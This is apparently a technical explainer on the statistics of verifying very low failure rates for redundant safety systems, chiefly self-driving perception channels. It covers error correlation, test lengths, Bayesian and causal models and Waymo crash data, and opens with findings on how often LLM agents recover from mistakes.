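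Recovery depended heavily on the task. In software engineering, agents solved the task after 72% of first mistakes, although they usually overlooked the mistake when reasoning. In computer use, they noticed the mistake more often but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test shows a coding agent that something is wrong and a passing test confirms the fix. With these recovery rates, the agent with a 50% chance of avoiding mistakes would succeed 86% of the time in software engineering and about 60% in computer use. A recovery rate measured on coding tasks with good tests should not be used for tasks without such tests.

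Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step, but 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. That probably explains part of the clustering, but some could come from hard tasks, on which agents make more mistakes throughout. Only an experiment that injects errors, like the one with the running totals, can show how much one mistake raises the chance of another.

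Whatever its cause, clustering makes an average error rate per step misleading. If the software-engineering figures applied to every run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong over time. These runs typically have 28 steps, and raising the average success rate to the 28th power would give an estimate of 25% of runs without a mistake. But a run stays free of mistakes as long as each correct step is followed by another correct one, which would happen in about 43% of runs. The pⁿ estimate is too low because it spreads the same mistakes over more runs.

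*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the largest group of runs, the original error typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of all the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it. In 31%, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Recovery was difficult partly because agents often changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

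Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures show what a recovery mechanism would have to correct but not how often agents recover. Returning an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have started again with the same fault.

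## How much testing a claim about the whole system needs

The most direct way to verify a combined error rate is to run the complete system on real demands and count its failures. This requires no assumption about how the components' failures are related, because a joint failure counts like any other, but it requires many demands.

### Tests without failures

The earlier bound for tests without shared failures also gives the length of a test. A system with failure rate p completes n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate below p with confidence 1 − α, testers must make this probability α at most, which for small p requires

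n ≥ −ln(α)/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p demands without a failure, so a claim of one failure in a million demands needs 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99.99% roughly triples the test, to 9.2 million demands. Lowering the claimed rate by a factor of ten makes the test ten times longer.

A car that has to brake for two pedestrians an hour would need 1.5 million hours to meet 3 million of them. The figure of 3 million also assumes that the demands are independent. With the design effect of 5.95 from the earlier example of pedestrians on the same drives, the test would need almost 18 million pedestrians.

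Testing a system for only as long as its claimed interval between failures proves very little. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a system with failure probability p has at least a 13.5% chance of completing 1/p demands without a failure. For small p, the actual chance is about 37%.

### Tests that allow failures

Even a good system can easily fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is four times lower than the claim, it passes only 47% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it has to be 28 times better than the claim. Testers can therefore choose a longer test and accept a few failures. A result of k failures in n demands supports a claimed rate of p if

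Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ α, summed over j from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability that a system with failure rate p would fail k times or fewer. The smallest p that satisfies the condition is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

| Failures allowed | Demands needed to claim one in a million | Chance that a system four times better passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 47% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 67% |
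| 2 | 6.3 million | 79% |
| 5 | 10.5 million | 95% |

When the claim is a rate λ per hour, the Poisson distribution replaces the binomial. The probability of exactly k failures in t hours is (λt)ᵏe^(−λt)/k!, so a test without failures must last at least −ln(α)/λ hours. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour with 95% confidence (α = 0.05) takes about 30 million hours without a failure, or 47 million with one.

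Testers must choose one row of the table before the test starts. Suppose they plan for 3.0 million demands, see a failure, extend the test to 4.7 million, see another and extend it to 6.3 million. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing under any single row, but a 9.4% chance if the testers can extend the test twice in this way.

### The Bayesian version

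A 95% confidence level is not the probability that a system meets its target, and Berk and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 20 of 100 sensors meet the target, and the test passes half of those 20 and 5% of the other 80. Then 10 good sensors and 4 bad ones pass, so almost 30% of the passing sensors miss the target.

Their Bayesian method gives the probability that the sensor meets its target, but it needs a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believes about the error rate before the test. They use a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x errors in t hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t, and the updated distribution gives the probability that the error rate is below any chosen value. They start from a = 0.5 and b = 0, a standard choice for testers with no earlier information. With this prior, they need 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without an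 error, about 2,200 years of non-stop driving, to be 95% sure that a sensor makes fewer than 10⁻⁷ safety-relevant errors per hour.

This is about a third less than the 3.0 × 10⁷ hours of the classical test. The whole difference comes from the prior, which favours very low error rates. Starting from a = 1 gives the same test length as the classical method. Berk and colleagues call their prior conservative, but testers who want a result that depends less on it would need the longer test.

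The test hours must also match the operating conditions. In a region where it snows 5% of the time, 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours must be in snow. If one error occurs during the test, the 95% limit rises to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the sensor misses its target. Berk and colleagues also insist on fixing the test length in advance.

They then consider a majority vote of three identical sensors. The second column of the next table gives the vote's error rate if each sensor makes exactly 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. The third gives the error-free hours each sensor needs to show that the vote meets a target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour. Some values are from the paper, and the rest follow from its model.

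| Error correlation ρ | Errors of the vote per hour | Test hours per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 40 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 600 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 570,000 |
| 0.31 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 12 million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 19 million |

A correlation of 10⁻⁵, far too small to notice in any ordinary data set, multiplies the vote's error rate by about 7 million. In the occlusion example, where the correlation is 0.31, testing the sensors separately reduces the hours of testing needed by only about a third.

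The 40 hours in the first row are too few even for independent sensors. The model counts two errors as simultaneous only if they fall within the same 0.05-second measurement cycle, but sensor errors often last longer. If each error lasted one second, the three independent sensors would need about 250 hours of testing each.

### Mobileye's case for testing channels separately

Mobileye distinguishes redundant sensors from complementary ones, which each sense only some elements of the scene and contribute to a single model of the surroundings. Its camera channel and its radar-LiDAR channel are redundant. Each senses all of these elements and builds its own full model, so the channels can at least be tested separately.

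The argument that separate testing is enough comes from the company's 2017 paper. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour caused by sensing mistakes, a thousand times lower than their figure for fatal accidents with human drivers. Testing this directly would take more than 10⁹ hours, which they equate to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. Any change to the planning software would require starting again, because the old recordings don't show how other road users would react to the new behaviour.

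For sensing, the paper relies on the majority vote of three subsystems described earlier, which were engineered independently and use different technologies. The vote's miss rate is at most 3cp², and the bound becomes 6cp² when false alarms are included, where p is the highest error rate allowed for a subsystem and c is the largest ratio of a joint error rate to the rate the product rule gives. With c = 1, a target of 10⁻⁹ allows each subsystem an error rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. The paper concludes that about 10⁵ examples are enough instead of 10⁹. For 95% confidence, each subsystem would need about 230,000 examples without an error, which is still far fewer than 10⁹.

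The paper assumes only approximate independence, so c may be larger than 1. It supports this assumption by saying that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The paper adds that in heavy fog the affected sensors would already have made the car drive slowly, so an emergency stop caused by a false alarm would not be dangerous. These are plausible engineering arguments, but the paper contains no measurement of c.

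Treating c as a modest constant is a stronger assumption than it may seem. For two subsystems with the same error rate p, c is about 1 + ρ/p, so if the correlation ρ stays fixed, c grows as the subsystems improve. If ρ is 0.01 and p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, c is almost 800. To reach 10⁻⁹, each subsystem's error rate would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and verifying that would take 180 million test examples without an error.

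Mobileye has since described its safety goal differently. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a mean time between failures at least as long as human drivers', which is much easier to test than a failure rate a thousand times lower. They consider this necessary but not sufficient, partly because human statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, and they also require eliminating "unreasonable risk".

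### How correlation removes the saving

Gottschalk and colleagues worked out how much labelled data a direct test of a car's perception would need, using German traffic in 2019. This is their most favourable case:

| Step | Frames |
|---|---|
| One frame every 10 metres for 250 million km, their lower estimate of the distance per death caused by a human driver | 25 billion |
| Three times as many, for 95% confidence | 75 billion |
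| Ten times as many, because automated cars should be ten times safer | 750 billion |
| Twice as many, because perception may use only half of the acceptable risk | 1.5 trillion |

At €0.775 per frame, the cheapest rate they consider, the labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. Under their least favourable assumptions, the number of frames rises to 23,000 trillion.

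Two independent channels, either of which is enough to detect other road users, would reduce the best case to 52.2 million frames, or about €40 million of labelling. This figure includes a separate test set for each channel and accounts for the higher confidence that two claims require. It is based on multiplying the channels' failure probabilities per kilometre. Multiplying them per frame would give only 5.2 million frames, because failures of the two channels in different frames of the same kilometre would no longer count as simultaneous.

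With an error correlation of 0.01, the best case rises again to 36.9 billion frames, which would cost about €29 billion to label. As calculated earlier, such a correlation limits the gain from redundancy to a factor of about 100. Separate test sets and higher confidence cancel more than half of that gain. A third channel with similarly weak correlations would reduce the requirement to about 5 billion frames. The image classifiers the researchers tested had correlations far above 0.01.

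### The cost of proving a low correlation

A developer might try to show in a smaller test that ρ is negligible and then use the product rule. This keeps most of the saving from independence only if ρ is no larger than about the error rate of a single channel. If the system may fail on a fraction p of demands, each of two independent channels may fail on √p of them, so the developer has to show that ρ is at most about √p.

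Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data this needs when the true correlation is exactly zero. The measured correlation then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N, where N is the number of demands. The upper limit of its confidence interval is z/√N, where z is about 1.6 for one-sided 95% confidence. Setting this equal to √p gives

N = z²/p, or 2.7/p.

Testing the complete system directly requires a test of length 3/p, so the developer has saved almost no testing. The paper's formula is for a two-sided interval, but its values, 2.7 and 13.8, are for a one-sided interval. The two-sided values are 3.8 and 15.1, which would make the paper's test slightly longer than the direct test.

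The two requirements are so close because the correlation depends on the same joint failures that the direct test counts. Under independence, the expected number of these failures in 2.7/p demands is only 2.7.

Conditional probability leads to the same result. Suppose the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the developer wants to claim that both detectors miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million. The LiDAR must then miss at most 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians the camera missed. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3,000 camera misses without a LiDAR miss, and collecting those takes 3 million pedestrians. If the camera missed only 1 in 10,000, the LiDAR could miss 1 in 100 of those, so 300 camera misses would be enough, but collecting them would still take 3 million pedestrians.

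### An older problem in software

Safety engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

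Butler and Finelli also tested two possible ways to shorten the testing time. The first uses reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate after the next repair from how the rate has fallen during debugging. They fitted such a model to six experimental programs and assumed its trend would continue indefinitely. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

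The other possibility is to test faster than real time. A system that receives one input a month can be tested in 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't run much faster than real time. For learned components, recorded demands may be quick to rerun, but someone still has to collect and label them. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming redundant components fail independently at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

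Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If testers begin with no useful information and then see t hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs for another s hours without a failure is about t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only about 50%, and raising that chance to 95% takes 19,000 failure-free hours. Testers can claim a much lower failure rate only if they had strong reasons to expect one before the test. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also says that the reliability levels science can justify are relatively modest.

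IEC 61508 is the main international standard for safety-related electronics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but recognises that such tests can very rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Staged failures

Several methods need fewer demands, but each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption. The simplest is to stage the failures of one component. Testers create 3,000 situations in which the camera misses a pedestrian and check whether the LiDAR does too, instead of waiting for 3 million pedestrians to produce 3,000 camera misses.

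The assumption is that the LiDAR finds the same share of pedestrians during staged camera misses as during real ones. If testers cover the camera's lens, the LiDAR will still find about 99% of pedestrians, but in the occlusion example it finds only 68% of those the camera really missed. Testers therefore have to recreate the causes of real misses, such as parked vans, and each cause has to account for the same share of misses in the tests as on the road.

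Staged failures are very good at revealing dependence, but they can't prove its absence, because getting the proportions right is difficult at low error rates. Suppose the test leaves out a cause that accounts for only 1 in 1,000 of the camera's misses but always makes the LiDAR fail too. That cause uses up the whole allowance of 1 LiDAR failure per 1,000 camera misses. To rule it out, testers would have to examine about 3,000 real camera misses, which again takes 3 million pedestrians.

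### Importance sampling

Importance sampling shortens a test by oversampling difficult conditions, as mentioned earlier. It weights each failure by the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test.

In the occlusion example, 2% of pedestrians are heavily occluded. If testers raise this share to 50% in the test sample, they weight each joint miss of an occluded pedestrian by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each joint miss of another pedestrian by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted count of joint misses, divided by the number of pedestrians tested, estimates the joint miss rate of 0.32% as precisely as an ordinary sample 25 times larger.

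The weights are accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If heavily occluded pedestrians actually make up 4% of the total, the estimate is too low by almost half. The method also helps only if testers have chosen the right conditions. If most joint misses came from an unknown cause among visible pedestrians, the test would need about twice as many demands as an ordinary one, because only half of its pedestrians would be visible. Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring the effect of a known common cause, but testers still need a large ordinary sample to put an upper bound on the effect of unknown ones.

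### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme-value methods use near misses to estimate the frequency of failures that testers have never seen. They need a continuous measurement, such as the distance left between the car and the pedestrian when the car stops. Testers fit a curve to the smallest distances and extend it to zero, where a collision begins. The usual choice for distances below a threshold is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability of falling short of the threshold by more than y is

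(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the probability falls. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

In an invented example, the car stops within 5 metres of the pedestrian in 1% of encounters, and σ is 0.5 metres. If ξ is 0, the estimated collision rate is about 1 in 2.2 million encounters. If ξ is 0.1, it is about 1 in 100,000. A test with 10,000 encounters would include about 100 such stops, and the standard error of ξ would be about 0.1, which is too large to tell the two values of ξ apart.

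The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of the near misses. This may be true of a detector that finds every pedestrian but is sometimes a little late. It is doubtful when neither sensor ever detects a pedestrian, because then the car doesn't brake, and none of the near misses resemble this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to counting how often safety drivers take over, because they expect the relationship between near misses and accidents to fail in the difficult, rare cases.

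### Conservative Bayesian inference

Berk's method requires a complete prior distribution, which few engineers could justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial one. For example, engineers might state only that design reviews and earlier tests make them 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million. The calculation then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

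If the claim is a rate of at most 1 in a million, the worst case puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million and the remaining 10% just above 1 in a million, where failure-free tests take longest to rule it out. After n demands without a failure, the odds that the system misses its claim are

(0.1/0.9) × e^(−n × 0.0000009).

If the engineers are 90% confident in the claim before testing, the probability that it is true reaches 95% after about 830,000 demands, compared with 3 million for the classical test. If they are only 50% confident, they need almost 3.3 million demands, slightly more than the classical test. The reduction in testing depends entirely on the earlier evidence, so if the 90% relied on assuming that two detectors fail independently, the result does too.

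### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a case in which multiplying is valid without assuming that two channels fail independently. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The pair can fail only if A fails on the demand and B has a fault, so

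P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault).

This works because whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the next demand. A difficult demand can make A more likely to fail without making B more likely to contain a fault. If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B has a fault, the chance that both fail on the next demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

Engineers still need to justify the 1%, for instance by proving mathematically that B meets its specification and estimating the chance that the proof or specification is wrong. They also need to allow separately for any misunderstanding that affects their confidence in both channels.

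The result could help with a learned planner paired with a short program that keeps the car slow enough to stop within the visible distance. The program would need reliable measurements, because even a fault-free program could allow an unsafe speed if it received a wrong estimate of that distance. The result doesn't help with a camera detector paired with a LiDAR detector, since both certainly miss some pedestrians.

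### What robotaxi mileage can support

Robotaxis have now driven enough miles to support some claims directly. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The counts in this table are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published.

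| Crashes that involved | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |

Although there were only three serious crashes, the difference from the human rate is too large to be luck. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's serious crash rate is one per 35 million miles, less than a seventh of the human rate. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, serious crashes and crashes that injured pedestrians than the average driver on comparable streets.

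An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, also found fewer crashes, though the reduction was smaller. It counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the rates at 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

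Some of the difference may come from the cars rather than the driving software. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years. The newer vehicles therefore probably don't explain most of the reduction, although Waymo's own comparison excludes motorways and snow.

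Waymo's mileage is not yet enough for a claim about deaths alone, as the company acknowledges. If human drivers caused one death per 250 million km (155 million miles), the figure Gottschalk and colleagues used for Germany, showing with 95% confidence that Waymo is at least as safe would take about 470 million miles without a death, or 740 million with one. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and at least one has been fatal. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Showing that Waymo is ten times safer than human drivers would take about 4.7 billion miles without a death, or another two decades at the 4 million miles a week it reported earlier in 2026.

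Driving 271 million miles is still not enough to verify much lower failure rates. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that distance takes about 9 million hours. Even for a type of failure that never happened in that time, the 95% upper bound is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is three times Berk and colleagues' target and more than 300 times the 10⁻⁹ in Mobileye's original paper.

These totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that it approves each release through a separate safety process. But a large fleet can test some claims about a new version quickly. If the whole fleet drove 4 million miles a week with it, less than four weeks without a serious crash would show that its serious-crash rate is below the human average. The public would be exposed to any new fault during those weeks, so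 this test can confirm the approval but not replace it.

A developer who only needs to claim fewer injuries than human drivers can use such data without arguing that the components are independent. Crash counts do not give the joint miss rate of the camera and the LiDAR, because a car can miss a pedestrian without hitting them. To measure that rate, the developer still needs labelled recordings.

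## Building a system estimate from component tests, scenarios and simulation

When a target failure rate is too low to test directly, developers can test the components, measure how often a car meets each kind of situation, and calculate the system's failure rate from both. Werling and colleagues work through one such calculation in full. They chose the example's numbers for clarity, so the results don't describe BMW's real system.

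The example is again the car stopped in the lane. An automated car is following another vehicle through a motorway traffic jam when that vehicle steers around the stopped car. The automated car's radar, camera and LiDAR channels then vote two-out-of-three on whether to brake.

### The target

Werling and colleagues begin with the harm they would accept from this scenario, one death per billion hours of driving, and work backwards. They assume that the scenario occurs once every 50 hours, that the car always crashes if it doesn't react, and that a tenth of these crashes are fatal. The system may therefore fail in at most

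10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or 1 in 2 million. They estimate that a direct test would take about 2 million encounters without a failure, which would mean 100 million hours on the road. Even then, the developer would have only about 63% confidence that the rate was low enough. Reaching 95% would take 6 million encounters.

### Measuring a distance instead of a failure

Werling and colleagues test a channel by recording its detection distance, which is how far away the stopped car is when the channel first locates it accurately enough. A pass-or-fail test, which records only whether the channel detects the car in time, would count a detection one metre too late as a complete miss, although braking at that point would still remove most of the approaching car's speed. Recording distances also gets more information from scarce test runs, because a thousand runs may contain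 only one or two failures but give almost a thousand distances.

### The Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. The quantities with arrows into X are called its parents. If the arrows form no loops, the probability of any combination of values is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

This is the chain rule, simplified so that each factor is conditioned only on the variables that directly affect it. Developers can therefore estimate each factor from a different data set.

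| Part of the network | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|
| The stopped vehicle's position and angle, and the automated car's speed | Fleet recordings |
| Whether the stopped vehicle is a car (72%) or a truck (28%) | Fleet recordings |
| Detection distance of each channel | 1,000 test-track runs |
| Collision speed | Equations of motion |
| Injury | Models fitted to accident data |

All three channels have the same parents (the stopped vehicle's offset and angle, and the automated car's speed), but no arrow connects one channel to another. Their detection distances are therefore correlated overall but independent once those factors are fixed.

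### Fitting the factors and the channels

Werling and colleagues fit a separate distribution to each continuous factor in the fleet data, then join the distributions with a Gaussian copula so that the factors vary together as they do on the road. For stopped cars, the strongest correlation is 0.24, between their sideways offset and how far they stick out into the lane. They use a separate copula for trucks.

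The next step is to draw 1,000 combinations of factors from this model and re-enact each one on a test track. Because the combinations appear in realistic proportions, the results need no reweighting. The three channels fail to detect the vehicle at all in 0, 1 and 2 runs. The estimated failure probability of each is

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2).

This estimate is the average of the Bayesian posterior distribution for the failure probability, if the testers start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It is equivalent to adding one failure and one success to the test results.

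The counts are the same as in the earlier pedestrian example, so the formula again gives about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. Werling and colleagues print these results as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, which is ten times too low. The error grows when voting multiplies the rates. With the correct values and independent failures, the vote fails in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, 22 times the target, whereas the printed values would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ and the vote would appear to meet the target.

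For runs in which a channel detected the vehicle, a regression predicts the logarithm of the detection distance from the offset, the angle and the speed. In the published example, these factors explain about 48% of the variance, and the simulation treats the rest as random noise.

### Simulating the encounters

Each simulated encounter starts with a random set of factors. The computer then draws a detection distance for each channel and works out when the car brakes. A channel requests braking when it has detected the vehicle and the gap is no longer than the safe stopping distance,

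v²/(2a) + vT + m,

where v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, T its reaction time and m a margin for control errors. Since two requests are enough, braking begins at the middle one of the three channels' distances. If d is the distance left after the reaction time and any control error, the collision speed is √(v² − 2ad), or zero if the car stops in time.

Suppose the car travels at 60 km/h, brakes at 7 m/s² and reacts in half a second, with no control error or margin. It needs about 28 metres to stop. If the channels detect the stopped vehicle at 40, 20 and 15 metres, the second braking request comes at 20 metres and the car hits the vehicle at about 39 km/h. A pass-or-fail model would record two failed channels and a crash at 60 km/h.

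Finally, the simulation converts collision speeds and vehicle masses into injury probabilities. From 100,000 simulated encounters, Werling and colleagues estimate the probability of severe or fatal injury at (5.6 ± 1.1) × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The benchmark is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for all scenarios together, based on invented statistics on human drivers. This scenario alone exceeds the benchmark by a factor of more than seven, so the design fails.

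The margin of error covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running more encounters would narrow it but would not correct a wrong failure rate or add a missing arrow. Measuring the effect of complete failures would also require more encounters, because at a rate of 1.1 in 100,000, the vote would fail completely in only about one of the simulated encounters.

### Finding what drives the risk

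Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the result. A local analysis changes one input slightly and recalculates the risk, which is useful for setting a threshold. A global analysis shows how the risk varies across the whole range of simulated inputs.

In the example, the car's own speed matters most. At higher speeds, all three channels detect the vehicle at shorter distances, because the car travels further while each channel confirms its detection. Braking distances also grow. More accurate brake control would make little difference.

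Werling and colleagues limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, and choose the limit so that the risk stays within the budget. They base this on fleet data showing that vehicles stop between lanes because the next lane is congested. They reject shortening the confirmation delay because it would cause more false braking, and lowering the system's speed limit because it would make the system unavailable too often.

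Lowering the speed addresses a common cause because it gives all three channels more time. Improving one channel would help only when that channel's distance decided the vote.

### Where independence comes back in

The network accounts for dependence that comes from offset, angle and speed, but two assumptions of independence remain.

The first concerns complete failures. Werling and colleagues give each channel one failure probability for the whole scenario and treat the failures as independent because the channels use different sensors and separate training data. They suggest splitting the data if engineers identify a common cause. They also mention alternatives such as the beta-factor model, but warn that dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

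The paper's own test illustrates the difficulty. One channel failed once in 1,000 runs and another failed twice. The measured error correlation ρ would be about zero if they never failed on the same run, and 0.71 if they did so once. With these failure counts, independent channels would have only a 0.2% chance of failing on the same run, so a shared failure would be strong evidence of dependence, but the paper doesn't report whether one occurred.

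The other assumption is that the noise in the detection distances is independent between channels once the three factors are accounted for. Dirt on the sensors or an unusual vehicle shape could make several channels detect late at once, and neither is among those factors. Werling and colleagues observe that errors in a camera's position and velocity estimates remain correlated after a regression, and they recommend a copula in such cases. Developers should check for the same kind of remaining correlation between channels.

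### Testing what remains

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the regression's prediction. Developers can calculate one for each channel in each run and check whether the residuals of different channels are correlated. This correlation is much easier to measure than the correlation between rare failures, because nearly every run provides usable data. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.03.

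Suppose all the channels respond to the factors in the same way, and the factors explain 48% of the variance for each. The log distances of any two channels then have a correlation of

0.48 + 0.52r,

where r is the correlation between their residuals. If r is 0.5, the total rises from 0.48 to 0.74. For two channels that are each dangerously late in 1% of encounters, a Gaussian copula then puts the joint rate at 0.31% instead of 0.12%. Even the lower figure is 12 times the product rule's.

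Residuals mostly reflect ordinary runs, so channels whose residuals look unrelated could still fail together in extreme conditions. Runs in which a channel never detected the vehicle have no detection distance, so they need a separate check.

To check the model's predictions of joint failures, developers should set some runs aside before fitting it, predict how many of them will contain two late or missing detections, and count them. A looser definition of "late" gives more events to compare. If the model predicts 12 such runs and developers count 25, chance is a poor explanation, because a count that high would occur less than once in 1,000 tests if the model were correct. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to validation data so that it doesn't influence the design.

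When the data can't determine the correlation ρ, developers can recalculate the result for several assumed values. The table shows the results for complete failures of the three channels, assuming the same ρ for each pair. Each entry is a range covering every possible rate of triple failures.

| Assumed ρ | Failures of the vote per million encounters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 11 |
| 0.001 | 10 to 17 |
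| 0.01 | 35 to 67 |
| 0.1 | 280 to 570 |
| 0.3 | 830 to 1,680 |

The target is 0.5 per million, so the design fails in every row. The table also suggests that the speed limit may not be enough. If a tenth of the crashes are fatal, as the target assumes, there would be 28 to 57 deaths per million encounters at a ρ of 0.1, about as many as all the severe and fatal injuries in the simulation. A lower speed would make these crashes less severe, but it wouldn't help the channels detect a vehicle that they miss completely. A ρ of 0.1 is also low compared with the image classifiers described earlier.

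### Causal networks and simpler models

Werling and colleagues recommend drawing the arrows in a Bayesian network from cause to effect when developers lack joint data, although an ordinary Bayesian network doesn't require this. Gansch and colleagues do require it, because developers can use a causal network to predict the effects of changing the system or its surroundings.

Their network of two redundant sensors, which uses invented data, shows the difference. The system's miss rate is 60% lower than average among unoccluded objects, but by the causal calculation, removing all occlusion would prevent 49% of misses. The two figures differ because unoccluded objects also tend to be larger and in lighter traffic, which lowers their miss rate further.

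The network also shows that a common cause can have little effect on the combined error rate. Between light and dense traffic, the first sensor's miss rate rises only from 1.4% to 1.6%, while the second's rises from 0.3% to 2.5%. The published probability tables imply that both sensors miss the same object 1.93 times in 10,000. The product rule gives 1.83, which is only slightly too low. A diagram of shared causes therefore can't show how wrong the product rule is unless it includes the probabilities.

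Gansch and colleagues have not yet validated the approach on a real system. They also model the sensors as independent given the causes listed in their network, so the network needs the same checks on shared residuals and joint failures.

A network of a whole car is hard to build and maintain. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a smaller model for each component. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, estimate the component's failure rate in each, and weight the rates by how often the situations occur. They update the estimates with new field data. If the car estimates a 70% probability of rain, the result counts as 0.7 of an observation for rain and 0.3 for dry weather.

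Herd and colleagues leave the combination of several components to future work. Developers have to multiply the components' failure rates within each situation and then average the results, as in the occlusion example, because averaging first gives the same figure as the product rule.

More situations also mean less data for each. With the estimate used for the braking channels, a situation with 20 trials and no failures gets a failure probability of 1/22, or 4.5%. This is suitably cautious for one rare situation, but across hundreds of them the starting assumption could largely determine the overall rate.

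### When operating conditions change

A system's failure rate can rise without any change to its components. In the occlusion example, if w is the share of pedestrians who are heavily occluded, the joint miss rate is

w × 0.4² + (1 − w) × 0.002².

If the cars move to a district with more parked vans and w rises from 2% to 5%, the joint miss rate rises from 0.32% to 0.80%. Each detector's own miss rate also rises, from about 1.0% to 2.2%, although neither detector has become worse at finding any particular kind of pedestrian.

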